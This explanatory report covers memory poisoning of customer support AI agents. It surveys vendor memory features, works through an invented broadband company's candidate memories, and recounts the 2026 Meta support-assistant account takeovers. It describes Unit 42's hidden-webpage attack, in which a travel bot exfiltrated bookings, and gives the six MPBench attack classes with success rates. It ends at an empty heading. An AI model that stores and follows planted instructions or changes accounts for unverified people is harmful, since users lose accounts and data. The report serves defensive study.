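# Memory gates against adversarial input in customer support agents

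## How support agents remember and what a memory gate decides

A customer support agent is a program that uses a large language model to answer a company's customers by chat, email or phone. Many can also act on a customer's account, for example by looking up an order, booking an engineer or changing a contact detail. The language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It works only from its context window, the text it can read at a given moment, which starts afresh with each conversation. Several vendors have therefore added long-term memory, which is text or records that an agent stores outside the current conversation and can read in later ones.

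Memory benefits customers mostly by sparing them from repeating themselves. *User memory* (Jiang, 2026), the support vendor Decagon's announcement of this feature, gives the example of someone who starts troubleshooting a fault, leaves, and comes back days later without having to explain it again. But anyone who can talk to the agent, or get it to read a document, can also try to plant something false in its memory. Memory poisoning is doing this deliberately so that the stored content steers the agent's later behaviour. Contamination is a broader term for false or harmful entries in memory, whether they come from an attacker or an honest mistake.

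A memory gate checks a candidate memory, which is a piece of information that the agent proposes to store, before it enters the store. The gate can admit, reject, edit or hold the candidate. The information it must check depends on how the agent turns a customer's remark into a stored entry.

### From a remark to an action

Suppose a customer of Northline, an invented broadband company, writes in about a slow connection and adds that she prefers email to phone calls. The agent observes this message along with the rest of the session, such as its own replies, results from the order database and any attachments. A separate step, often another call to a language model, extracts the candidate memory "prefers email". The gate decides what to do with the candidate, and the system stores it if the gate lets it through. When the customer returns a month later, a search retrieves the entry and puts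 it in the model's context window. The agent then acts on it by emailing her the appointment details instead of phoning.

AWS's *How it works*, the documentation for AgentCore Memory, a service on which companies can build agents, describes much the same sequence. Each message becomes a timestamped event that nobody can alter. A background process extracts facts from those events and merges them with those already stored. A later search by meaning retrieves the relevant records.

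Extraction can begin before the conversation ends. Salesforce's *Memory Extraction* describes a cycle that runs when unprocessed messages fill about half of the model's context window, after a set interval, and when the session closes. Salesforce's *Agentic Memory* reports that new entries become available within seconds of extraction.

Retrieval can be just as automatic. Twilio's *Conversation Memory concepts*, which covers the memory feature of a communications platform, describes a search that runs on every turn of a text conversation for agents that use Twilio's own framework. A Twilio tutorial shows how a customer's words can reach the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives to the model. At the end of a call, software writes a plain-language summary, and a language model extracts the customer's preferences from it. At the start of the next call, the framework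 inserts those preferences, by then paraphrased twice, into the system prompt beside the company's own instructions.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe such a memory system as a triple, M = (S, W, R). S is the persistent store, W is a write function that maps the current context to an update of the store, and R is a retrieval function that maps a query to a subset of the stored entries. A memory gate belongs inside W, after extraction and before S changes. A retrieval screen, which checks a stored memory again just before it reaches the model, belongs inside R. Dash and colleagues find that agents typically have no validation between the model's decision to write and the write itself.

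### Where an entry can land

Per-customer memory holds entries about one customer, which the agent reads only when serving that customer. Northline's note about email is an example. If it were false, one person would get the wrong sort of message. Shared memory holds entries that the agent may use for any customer, such as past solutions or procedures. A wrong repair step in shared memory reaches everyone who reports the same fault.

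The system of record is the company's authoritative database of accounts, orders and entitlements, which is separate from the agent's own notes. Northline's order database records when a router arrived, whether or not the agent remembers it. A memory gate guards only the notes. If the agent has permission to change the account database directly, those changes bypass the gate and need their own check.

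A memory's content matters as well as its reach. Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into factual memory (preferences, policies and domain knowledge), experience memory (past actions and their outcomes) and procedural memory (step sequences the agent loads and follows). They rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it governs what the agent executes, whereas a fact only informs its reasoning. In support work, experiences and procedures are also the most likely to be in a shared store, since a fix for one customer's router is worth keeping mainly because it may help other customers.

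Even a vendor's own description sometimes leaves it unclear which agents can read a given memory entry. Salesforce says it links facts and preferences to an individual and makes them available to any agent in the same data space that deals with that person. But under access control, on the same page, it says each agent reads only its own data. A company would have to test how far a false fact could spread between its sales agent and its support agent.

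### What current products keep, and what they check

Intercom's support agent, Fin, has a memory feature in beta that is on by default in every workspace of Intercom's service product. It works only for identified users, over messenger and email. Salesforce turns memory extraction on by default for agents registered through its interface and off for those registered through code. The table shows what four vendors document.

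| Product | What it keeps about a customer | Who can see or change an entry | Documented check on a new entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | Recent messages and conversation summaries for 45 days; personal facts for 180 days | Customers can neither view nor edit it directly; the company's staff cannot view it directly | None |
| Salesforce | Conversation summaries and profile facts, with no expiry; preferences, which fade unless reinforced | Developers can create, update and delete entries through an API | Removal of duplicates; newer information wins a conflict |
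| Twilio | Observations and summaries; also traits and identifiers such as name, contact details and account tier | Developers can update entries through an API | Comparison with existing entries; poorly supported contradictions go |
| Decagon, per Jiang | Conversation history; feature requests, sentiment and stated preferences | The company, which also sets redaction and expiry | Authentication of the user; none on content |

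Staff can see from the event log that Fin used memory in a conversation, but they cannot open the memory to see what it contained. If Fin has stored something false about a customer, neither the customer nor the employee handling the complaint can look at the entry.

The rules for handling contradictions come closest to a gate. Salesforce favors the newer statement. Twilio generally updates the old entry too, but it discards an observation that contradicts an existing one and lacks concrete detail or supporting evidence. If an observation matches nothing already on the profile, Twilio adds it as it stands. Under AWS's default prompts for facts, the model adds a contradicting fact as a new entry and leaves the old one in place. All three rules compare new information with earlier entries. A liar can supply concrete detail as easily as an honest customer can, and can prevail under a rule that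 favors the newer statement by speaking last.

AWS's default extraction prompt allows the model to extract facts only from the user's messages, with the agent's replies as context. This should keep out tool call results, but it doesn't protect against documents that a customer pastes into the chat. The prompt also bars the model from using outside knowledge, so any comparison with the company's order records would have to happen in another step.

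Salesforce gives each preference a confidence score between 0 and 1, and caps inferred preferences at 0.75. The score reflects how plainly the customer said something, which has little to do with whether it is true. Twilio's *Conversation Memory overview* mentions screening for a different purpose, a minimal filter against the categories of personal data that European law treats as sensitive. Twilio asks companies to review all outputs themselves.

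The documentation for Fin, Salesforce and Twilio describes no step that checks a candidate memory against the system of record or considers who supplied it. Neither does Jiang's announcement or *Agent Data Platform*, a product page from Sierra, another support vendor. This is weak evidence about what the products do, since vendors may run checks that they don't publish. In *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*, Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan describe Salesforce's plans for "strict write and read gates", with source tracking and a preference for trusted enterprise records over casual conversation. Their pipeline adds, updates, deletes or disregards each candidate. That would be a memory gate in the full sense, but they present it as work in development and give neither the criteria nor any test results.

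MemberJunction's *Agent Memory Guide*, written for a general agent framework rather than for customer support, gives a more exact specification. It lists guards that ordinary code enforces on every write. During a run, the agent may store only descriptive notes, meaning preferences and context. A human or a separate memory manager must promote any memory that would work as a rule of behaviour. The agent may make at most five writes per run by default, and it can narrow the scope of an entry but never broaden it. These guards would stop a planted instruction from entering memory as an instruction, but they would do much less to stop a false description, such as a note about a refund that nobody promised.

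### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which content reaches long-term memory. They distinguish the channels by what triggers the write and what determines the stored content. Their benchmark, MPBench, tests attacks through all four.

The simplest way to create a memory is to tell the agent explicitly what to save. The agent saves it without further reasoning, so the request determines both when the agent saves and what it saves. For example, a Northline customer might type "remember that I work nights." A similar sentence in a document has the same effect if the model fails to distinguish the document's text from the customer's.

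A standing instruction lets an agent save facts without anyone asking it to. The company's system prompt contains a policy such as "store relevant information", and the model checks whatever comes in against it. Because the policy is vague, a false statement that sounds relevant satisfies it as well as a true one.

The third channel is summarising, which Dash and colleagues call compaction. When the context window fills up or the session ends, the model condenses what happened and stores the summary. Statements from the customer, tools and attachments all go into the same summary, which may not show which source each came from. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that even a properly authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed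 a claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes reduced the agents' later reliance on the claim. At Northline, a summary might turn "I think someone said I could get my money back" into "was promised a refund".

Finally, an agent can turn a solved case into a reusable procedure. It does this when it judges its work worth repeating, after an unfamiliar sequence of steps succeeds, after it recovers from an error, or after the user corrects it. Bhonsle and colleagues want agents to consult successful past sessions in similar situations, and AWS offers a step called reflection that generates insights across several episodes. Of the four channels, this one is the most likely to feed shared memory. If a step was wrong but did no visible harm in the original case, the agent would save it with the rest of the procedure.

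A filter that looks for commands can help with explicit requests. It has less to detect in the other three channels, because a plausible sentence in a manual or a chat can enter memory without containing a command.

### Prompt injection, memory poisoning and who supplies the falsehood

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, worded so that the model follows it as though it came from someone with authority. A Northline customer might upload a letter containing a hidden line that directs the agent to waive a fee. Obeying it does real damage, but the attacker needs the letter in the context window each time. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that the effect of prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a planted memory may come back weeks later in a conversation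 that doesn't involve the attacker. The two attacks can overlap, since the injected text may be an instruction to remember something. Memory poisoning can also happen without injection, as when a customer lies and the agent writes it down.

For a poisoning attack to work, the agent must store the hostile content and later retrieve it and act on it. The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the hostile content gets into the store. The activation rate is the share in which stored hostile content later changes what the agent does. Some studies, including Dash and colleagues', calculate their version of the activation rate only over attempts in which injection succeeded. In that case, a rate of 50% on each means that one attack in four succeeds at both steps.

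In customer support, false content can come from four kinds of source. A genuine customer seeking an advantage may misstate what the company owes them. An impersonator may pose as someone else, which is easier where the agent recognises people loosely. The small support vendor Unless, for example, matches sessions to customers by inferred identity as well as by email address and account number, according to its *Living Memory*. A third party may have written the document, web page or email that the agent reads on a customer's behalf. Finally, the model may misread an honest conversation.

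Research on memory poisoning does not cover these evenly. Dash and colleagues study an attacker who can plant text in external material but cannot impersonate the user or send messages as the user. They also exclude memory stores shared by several users. These limits make sense for a personal assistant, whose owner has little reason to deceive it. But a support agent serves strangers, some of whom could gain money from a false note on their own file.

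### Northline's six candidate memories

Suppose that Northline's agent has proposed the following six entries over a few weeks.

| | Candidate memory | Where it came from | True? | Store it would enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Prefers email" | The customer | Yes | Per-customer |
| 2 | "Replacement router delivered 3 March" | The order system | Yes | Per-customer |
| 3 | "Was promised a refund at any time" | The customer | No | Per-customer |
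| 4 | "Contact address is now a new one" | An impersonator | No | Per-customer |
| 5 | "For fault E17, call this number" | An attached document | No | Shared |
| 6 | "Cancelled in May" | The model's misreading of "March" | No | Per-customer |

The gate has access to every column except "True?". Without that column, the refund claim has the same form as the preference for email, since in both a customer is saying something about her own dealings with Northline. The wrong cancellation date looks as reliable as the correct delivery date, and the E17 entry reads like any other line in a technical manual.

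In *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let a gate admit a candidate as a new memory, update an existing memory that the candidate supersedes, or reject the candidate as redundant or unreliable. Quarantine is also valuable against adversaries. It holds a candidate where the agent cannot act on it until a person or a later check confirms or discards it. A gate can also edit a candidate's wording. Northline's gate could change "was promised a refund at any time" to "customer says that an employee promised a refund at any time", which is true and still useful to whoever takes the next call. To do this, the gate needs provenance, a stored note of where a memory came from, who supplied it and how that person was authenticated.

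A gate can err by admitting a false or harmful memory, which contaminates the store, or by refusing a true and useful one, which is a false rejection. Wrongful admissions are measured as a share of all bad candidates, and false rejections as a share of all good ones. Good candidates will usually far outnumber bad ones. If Northline's agent proposed 10,000 memories a week and 50 of them were bad, a gate that stopped 90% of the bad ones and refused 2% of the good ones would block 45 false entries and discard 199 true ones. Whether that result is good overall depends on what each entry would have done. Quarantine complicates the count, because a true memory that nobody confirms is as useless to the customer as a rejected one.

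The gate can check some of the six against the system of record. Northline's database holds the delivery and cancellation dates, so the gate can confirm the delivery date and correct the cancellation date. Alternatively, the agent can skip the memory and look the date up when it needs it, which avoids keeping a copy that may become outdated. A record of entitlements might show that no open-ended refund exists, though it could hardly prove that no employee ever promised one. No database can verify a preference for email, but the customer is the authority on that, so her statement is enough if it really came from her. Northline's own technical staff need to confirm the E17 number, since the customer who attached the document may not know whether it is right.

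The change of address is harder to judge because an attacker's request and one from a customer who had really moved would both contradict the database. The two requests can be worded identically, so the gate needs a record of how the speaker proved their identity.

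## The Meta support assistant that changed account details for the wrong people

In spring 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's automated support for help getting in. They asked it to use a new email address from then on, a request that closely resembled the one behind Northline's disputed change of address. Meta's systems acted on these requests without confirming that the people making them owned the accounts.

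### From launch to breach notice

Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025 and started a wider rollout on Facebook and Instagram on 19 March 2026. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), which the company updated for the rollout, the assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, and would later be able to do the same on Instagram. Meta also began offering it, in select cases in the United States and Canada, to people who could not log in to either service. These people are much harder to serve safely than logged-in users, who have already supplied a password. Someone who is locked out may have no way to prove they own the account, so it is hard to tell an owner from a thief.

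By 31 May, instructions for abusing the assistant were spreading on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker made his location appear to be near the target's home, started a password reset, and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, quotes a description of the next step, in which the attacker gave the code back to the assistant and received a button for choosing a new password. The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at the new address, not that the account was his.

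Meta discovered the attacks on 31 May. The next day its spokesman Andy Stone posted that "This issue has been resolved", and on 5 June the company wrote to state attorneys general. Meta explained in its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), that the system should have rejected any email address that did not match the one on the account. Instead, it sent a password reset link to whatever address the person gave. Press reports describe the new address being attached to the account, but the letter doesn't mention this. In both versions the attacker could set a new password and shut the owner out.

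The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists a total of 20,225 people. According to Meta's letter, the 37 people counted in Nebraska had accounts without two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password), where someone had reset the password through the tool and an unauthorised person had probably logged in. Meta calls this count an upper bound because some of the people who reset the passwords may have been the real owners. The flaw may therefore have let some honest customers back into their accounts, and even with hindsight Meta could not exclude them from the count.

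*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) describes internal documents that give a larger figure of about 34,000 affected accounts. According to the documents, attackers breached 20,000 of these, and there were more than 3,500 changed usernames. Short usernames sell for high prices, which explains much of the interest. Isaac and Tan do not explain what happened to the other 14,000 accounts. In some cases, an attacker may have reset the password but failed to get past a second check, though that is a guess.

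### What remains in dispute

Meta told Maine that the breach occurred on 17 April, 44 days before it discovered the problem. But Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, according to a 404 Media report cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Isaac and Tan's article dates the hackers' discovery to May in its text and to March in a photo caption. These dates could describe different stages, with discussion of the weakness in March, the earliest takeover Meta found in April, and a rush of takeovers at the end of May. Meta's date is the best evidence for when the takeovers started, but it doesn't show when the flaw first appeared.

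The evidence on two-factor authentication is better. Meta's letter says that attackers could log in only where the owner hadn't enabled it, and Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video said the same. The hackers had little reason to understate what they could do. But Engadget reports that security researchers claim the method worked even on protected accounts. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a software researcher known for taking apps apart, said she lost a secondary account despite having two-factor authentication on. Attackers may have used another technique on her account. Meta's total can't settle the matter, because Meta's definition excludes every account with the protection enabled. Two-factor authentication probably stopped this method in most cases, but nobody has publicly shown that it always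 did.

It is less clear whether takeovers continued after 1 June. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) describes new complaints on 2 June and Telegram members who claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority reports that they also accused Meta of only removing a button and leaving the underlying route open. But Meta says in its letter that it disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. The people on Telegram were also advertising stolen accounts for sale, so they had a motive to exaggerate. Some owners who complained may have been late to notice an earlier theft, and others may have mistaken Meta's own password reset emails for an attack. TechCrunch cautions that the accounts may not all have been hacked with the same technique. Meta disputes even the best-known example, the dormant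 Obama White House account. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta confirmed that the account was hacked but not that the hacker used the assistant.

### A failure of authorisation, with no poisoned memory

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation decides what that person may do. Meta's recovery system let someone it had not authenticated change an account's password. This was a failure of authorisation in a change to the system of record. Nobody has shown that the attackers poisoned the assistant's memory, or that the assistant kept any memory of these conversations. A memory gate would not have stopped the takeovers, because the password changes never passed through a memory store.

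People disagree about how much the language model is to blame. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares chatbots to human support staff, whom a determined caller can talk into granting access. Stone told Isaac and Tan that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself" and blamed back-end checks. That explanation serves Meta's interests, but it fits the evidence reasonably well. The reported requests were short and polite and used no elaborate tricks. Ordinary code could have compared the two email addresses before sending anything, however persuasive the conversation had been. Meta says it will fix that comparison before it relaunches the tool.

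But Meta had also chosen to have a conversational agent handle requests for an operation this sensitive. A stricter model might have refused some of the requests, but its decision would still have depended on what the person typed, and it would have turned away honest people who typed the same thing. TechCrunch notes that thieves used to steal valuable usernames by bribing insiders at telecom companies, so The Next Web is too generous to human agents when it argues that one would have verified the requester's identity.

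The incident matters for memory gates because a support agent's conversation with an unverified person led to a change that outlasted the conversation. A planted memory also persists, and may be harder to notice. The affected Instagram users found out when they lost access to their accounts, but a Northline customer whose file contains a stranger's email address could use her broadband for months without any sign of it.

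### What the wording can reveal

An impersonator supplied Northline's fourth candidate memory, "Contact address is now a new one". Suppose that the gate runs a content check, which uses only the text of the candidate and the messages behind it. That text contains a valid email address, an ordinary reason for the change, and no command aimed at the model. A genuine request could read the same.

Suppose owners and impostors are equally likely to send any given request text x, so that P(x | owner) = P(x | impostor) for every x. Any rule based only on the text must then admit the same share of both groups, so a rule that stops 90% of impostors would also stop 90% of owners. Real impostors may be less careful. For example, they may send identical messages about dozens of accounts, which a content check could catch, but they could avoid detection by rewording the message with almost no effort.

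An authentication check tests whether the person can do something that the owner can do and a stranger probably can't, such as opening the mailbox already on file. It doesn't rely on the text of the request. Suppose Northline receives 1,000 requests to change an address, 10 of them from impostors, and that 80% of owners can still open the old mailbox but one impostor in ten has broken into it. If Northline requires confirmation from the old address, 792 owners and one impostor get through. The check stops nine impostors and leaves 198 owners needing another way to prove who they are. These numbers are invented, but the problem for owners is real, because people often change an address after losing access to the old one.

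Evidence from outside the text can also be weak. Engadget reports that Meta's assistant seems to have relied on the requester's location, which attackers could fake with common software. The code sent to the new email address would have caught a typing error in the address, but it didn't verify the requester's identity, since any impostor could receive it in his own mailbox.

### Checks on authority and their price

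The table compares checks that Northline could apply to a change of contact or recovery details. The drawbacks follow from how each check works and are not measured rates.

| Check | What an impostor needs to get past it | Cost to a customer who really has lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to the new address | Any mailbox | A minute or so |
| Confirmation through the old address | Control of the old mailbox | She cannot pass if that mailbox is gone |
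| Second factor that she set up earlier | Her phone or security key | A lost phone blocks her as well |
| Notice to the existing contact, with an immediate change | Enough time to act before she reads it | Almost none |
| Notice followed by a waiting period | An owner who misses the notice for the whole period | Days without access, or with messages going to a dead address |
| Identity check by video or by staff | A convincing forgery, or a careless or corrupt employee | Delay, and handing over a private image or document |

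Notifying the account owner of a change does not verify who requested it. The real owner has to object, so a notice works much better with a waiting period than with an immediate change. Even then, it fails if nobody reads it. The Obama White House account had posted nothing since 2017, and an account like that may have no one watching its mailbox. A waiting period could also delay urgent help at Northline, where a customer without a connection might need an engineer's appointment the next day. Northline could arrange the visit in the current chat and delay only the change of address.

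When people have lost their usual means of proof, Meta can already recognise a familiar device or accept an optional selfie video. Northline has no customer photographs to compare with a video, but it can check whether a chat comes from the customer's own broadband line. If it does, the person is probably in the customer's home, but could be a former partner who still lives there.

Stricter checks do hurt people. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, victims said they had no way to reach a human. In *Isgur v. Meta* (2026), a proposed class action, a San Diego woman who joined Facebook to keep in touch with family across the country is suing for damages and to regain access to her account. Her claims are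 allegations, but the case shows how much a lost account can matter to its owner.

Meta says that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the United States and Canada during 2025. The increase is relative and Meta gives no starting rate, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%. The figure also predates the assistant's wider rollout, so it doesn't measure how many honest people the flawed tool helped. After the attacks, Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and leave the rest of its automated support running, according to internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe. In September 2026 Meta's product page still listed password resets and changes of contact information among the assistant's functions.

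Quarantine is the sensible outcome for candidate 4 until the customer passes a check that doesn't depend on the new address. Until then, Northline's agent would keep using the old address and send a notice there. It could store a different, dated note: "someone in an unverified chat asked to change the contact address". That note is true whoever made the request, and it would help an employee who later sees a second attempt.

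Northline's checks must also take the old address from the account database, never from the agent's notes. Otherwise an impostor who got candidate 4 into memory could ask for a password reset a week later. The agent would retrieve the false note, send the confirmation code to the impostor's mailbox and accept the correct code as proof that he was the customer.

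## Poisoned documents that enter memory through summaries and automatic saving

The people who abused Meta's assistant had to talk to it themselves, but an attacker can also hide text in a web page or attachment and rely on an honest customer to show it to the agent. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, an October 2025 report by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates this on a travel booking bot, which does much the same work as a customer support agent.

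### A travel bot that stored a stranger's instructions

Unit 42 built the bot on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents that use outside tools. The bot could book, look up and cancel trips, and read web pages. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model and kept a separate memory for each user. Unit 42 used Amazon's standard prompts for running the agent and summarising sessions. It did not enable Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for harmful content and prompt attacks.

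In the demonstration, an attacker persuades a user to give the bot a link to a guide to American national parks. The page also contains instructions below the guide that a browser doesn't display. The bot fetches the page and answers the user's question normally. When the session ends, Bedrock uses a language model to summarise the whole record, including the text of the page. The hidden text imitates the markers that separate the conversation from the summariser's instructions. The model therefore treats part of the page as instructions and writes them into the summary under an invented heading, "validation goal".

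Several days later, the user comes back to book a flight. Bedrock places the stored summary in the system prompt, and the bot follows the attacker's text as part of its instructions. It books the flight and sends the booking details to the attacker's website. The user sees only an ordinary confirmation. She had no warning in the earlier session either, because the attacker wrote the hidden text for the summariser, not for the agent answering her.

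Unit 42 reports one working demonstration and no success rate, so the work shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. The theft depended on a tool that could contact any web address. If Northline's agent had no such tool, the attacker could not collect data this way, but the false entry would still be in memory and could mislead the customer.

The standard summary prompt made the attack easier. It required two topics, the user's goals and the assistant's actions, but let the model add others. The prompt also included an instruction never to forget any detail. Ordinary code that accepted only the two required topics would have rejected "validation goal". An attacker who knew about this check could have tried to get the same text filed under the user's goals.

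### Amazon's response

Unit 42 showed the work to Amazon before publishing it. Amazon replied that the concerns were easy to mitigate and that Guardrails with the prompt-attack policy was effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock itself has no vulnerability here and that Guardrails and Bedrock's default pre-processing prompt can stop this particular attack, but it doesn't report any tests with either one enabled.

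The pre-processing prompt has a model judge whether the user's input is safe. Here the user had typed only a harmless request and a link, so the defence would depend mostly on Guardrails and on which text they inspected. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that content from tools can influence an agent before model-level guardrails have evaluated it, and recommends a further check on what each tool returns. That advice concerns a different toolkit, so it doesn't prove that Guardrails would have missed the national parks page, but it does make Amazon's short answer to Unit 42 look too confident.

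Amazon's general guidance goes beyond filtering prompts. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* tells developers to build what amounts to a memory gate, which validates all data before it enters memory, rejects or quarantines whatever breaks policy, and sends suspicious inputs to a person. Elsewhere, AWS calls the retrieval of outside content "the most commonly missed surface" for prompt injection. Amazon has closed Bedrock Agents to new customers, though existing customers can still use it, according to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*. The documentation for its successor, AgentCore, also warns developers about memory poisoning.

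### Why a summary hides where its content came from

Bedrock gives its summariser a record that labels what the user typed, what a tool returned, and so on. The summary arranges the same material by topic and its format has no field for the source, so a reader cannot tell whether a sentence came from the user or from a page the user had never seen.

Northline's fifth candidate memory, "For fault E17, call this number", could lose the record of its origin in the same way. Suppose a customer finds a repair guide online and attaches it to her ticket, not knowing that a fraudster wrote it.

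| Stage | What the text says | What still shows the source |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | "For fault E17, call this number" | File name, uploader and time of upload |
| Session record | The same sentence, inside the result of the file-reading tool | The label on the tool result |
| Summary | "Router shows E17. The recommended step is to call this number" | The date of the session |
| Later conversation | The summary's sentence, in the system prompt | Nothing, and it now sits among the company's own instructions |

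The summariser has to shorten the text, and phrases such as "according to the attached guide" are easy to cut. The word "recommended" is still accurate, but the reader can no longer tell who made the recommendation.

Dash and colleagues give two further reasons. A language model can't reliably identify the source of a statement when several sources share its context window, and summarising prompts seldom instruct it to separate trusted from untrusted material. Repetition makes the problem worse, because if one document makes a claim three times in different words, the summariser may treat the claim as important or as something several sources agree on.

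Bedrock's summariser also receives the summaries of earlier sessions as background. A false sentence could therefore pass from an old summary into a new one, where it would look as if it had come up twice. AWS lets companies delete summaries after 1 to 365 days, but that period would start again each time the sentence was copied into a new summary.

The gate can't recover the source of a statement from a finished summary, so the system has to record it before the summary is written. Northline could use ordinary code to label each statement taken from a file with that file's identity, or it could summarise the customer's messages and her attachments separately. AWS says Bedrock writes its summaries after the session has ended. Nobody is waiting for a reply by then, so a slow, careful check would inconvenience the customer very little.

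### How often models store and use a false memory

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks succeed on assistants running on six models. They planted text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and gave the assistants 700 combinations of a document and a false memory about the user. The false memory concerned a preference, a belief or the assistant's manner in 500 combinations, and how the assistant should use tools or carry out work in the other 200. The attacker could not see the user's memory or take part in later conversations.

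The planted text followed one reusable pattern. One language model proposed versions of it, another criticised those that failed, and the researchers tested the successful ones on assistants not used in the search. A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a made-up user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models when they managed their own memory. The high success rates below therefore apply to a persistent attacker who can test and refine the text.

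The table gives the injection rate when the model itself selected what to save. The last two columns show how often a retrieved false memory changed the assistant's behaviour in a later conversation on a related subject.

| Model | False preference stored | False working instruction stored | Preference followed once retrieved | Instruction followed once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
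| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored a false working instruction, but it followed 60% of those it later retrieved. A model that rarely saves such instructions may still follow the ones it finds in memory, which is a good reason to put effort into the check before storage.

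Many support products extract memories in a separate step, as Salesforce and AWS do. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which a separate memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to save. Injection rates were lower for every model, ranging from 13.6% to 86.4% for preferences and from 5.5% to 82.5% for working instructions. These figures are more relevant to customer support, though none of the tests used a support agent.

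Retrieval depended on what the later conversation was about. When the user asked about something related to the false memory, the system retrieved it at least 90% of the time with every model. For unrelated questions, it did so 3% to 18% of the time. Across all three steps, from storage to changed behaviour, attacks with false preferences succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations. With working instructions they succeeded in 3% to 66%, and in unrelated conversations they succeeded in no more than 5%.

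A customer whose router shows the E17 fault will ask about that fault, so the E17 entry will be relevant to the question. A retrieval screen that tests only for relevance would therefore let the false number through every time it could do harm.

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants, choosing ones that had already worked. The false memory was stored in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. Because of how the attacks were chosen, these results show that real products are vulnerable but don't show how often a new attack would succeed. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini, so Northline might be able to reduce its risk by changing the software around its model instead of the model itself.

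### Saving freely and loading everything

MPBench, a benchmark from Dash and colleagues, contains 3,240 attacks and covers email, files, web pages and other everyday work. It compares two agents that run on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, searches its memory only when it decides to. HERMES, from the AI company Nous Research, saves more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session.

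The attacks fall into six classes. Explicit command insertion hides an instruction in outside content telling the agent to remember something. Conditional command insertion makes the instruction depend on an ordinary reply from the user, so that a "yes" to some other question seems to authorise it. Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim until the summariser treats it as important. Policy-conformant fact injection states a falsehood that looks worth saving. False precedent insertion describes a made-up past success that includes the attacker's step. Skill-procedure insertion adds a harmful step to a task that the agent then saves as a reusable procedure.

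| Attack class | Write channel | Stored by OpenClaw | Acted on once stored | Stored by HERMES | Acted on once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Explicit request | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Conditional command | Explicit request | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeated claim | Summary | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | Standing instruction | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False precedent | Standing instruction | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
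| Harmful procedure | Saved procedure | Not supported | Not supported | 58% | 62% |

The gap between OpenClaw and HERMES was widest when the agent followed a standing instruction to save useful information. Averaged over the two classes in that channel, OpenClaw stored 20% of the false entries and HERMES stored 69%. HERMES has a looser policy on what to keep. It also condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, so an attacker can easily supply enough text to trigger a summary while the false claim is still in context.

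HERMES loads its memory at the start of each session, so a false entry is present whatever the user asks. OpenClaw acts on a false entry only if it searches its memory and finds the entry, which adds a step at which the attack can fail. Multiplying the two rates for plausible false facts gives about one success in 200 attacks on OpenClaw and about one in four on HERMES.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this gap comes from loading and how much from the agents' other differences. An agent that seldom searches its memory, like OpenClaw, will also miss true entries as well as false ones, and MPBench doesn't measure how often either agent recalled something useful. At Northline, an agent that never searched its memory would be hard to poison, but it would keep phoning a customer who prefers email.

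Dash and colleagues also used only one model, so the rates may differ with other models. In the email, messaging and web tests, they put the hostile text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat the contents as untrusted. A support agent that reads an unlabelled attachment might do worse.

### What existing injection filters catch

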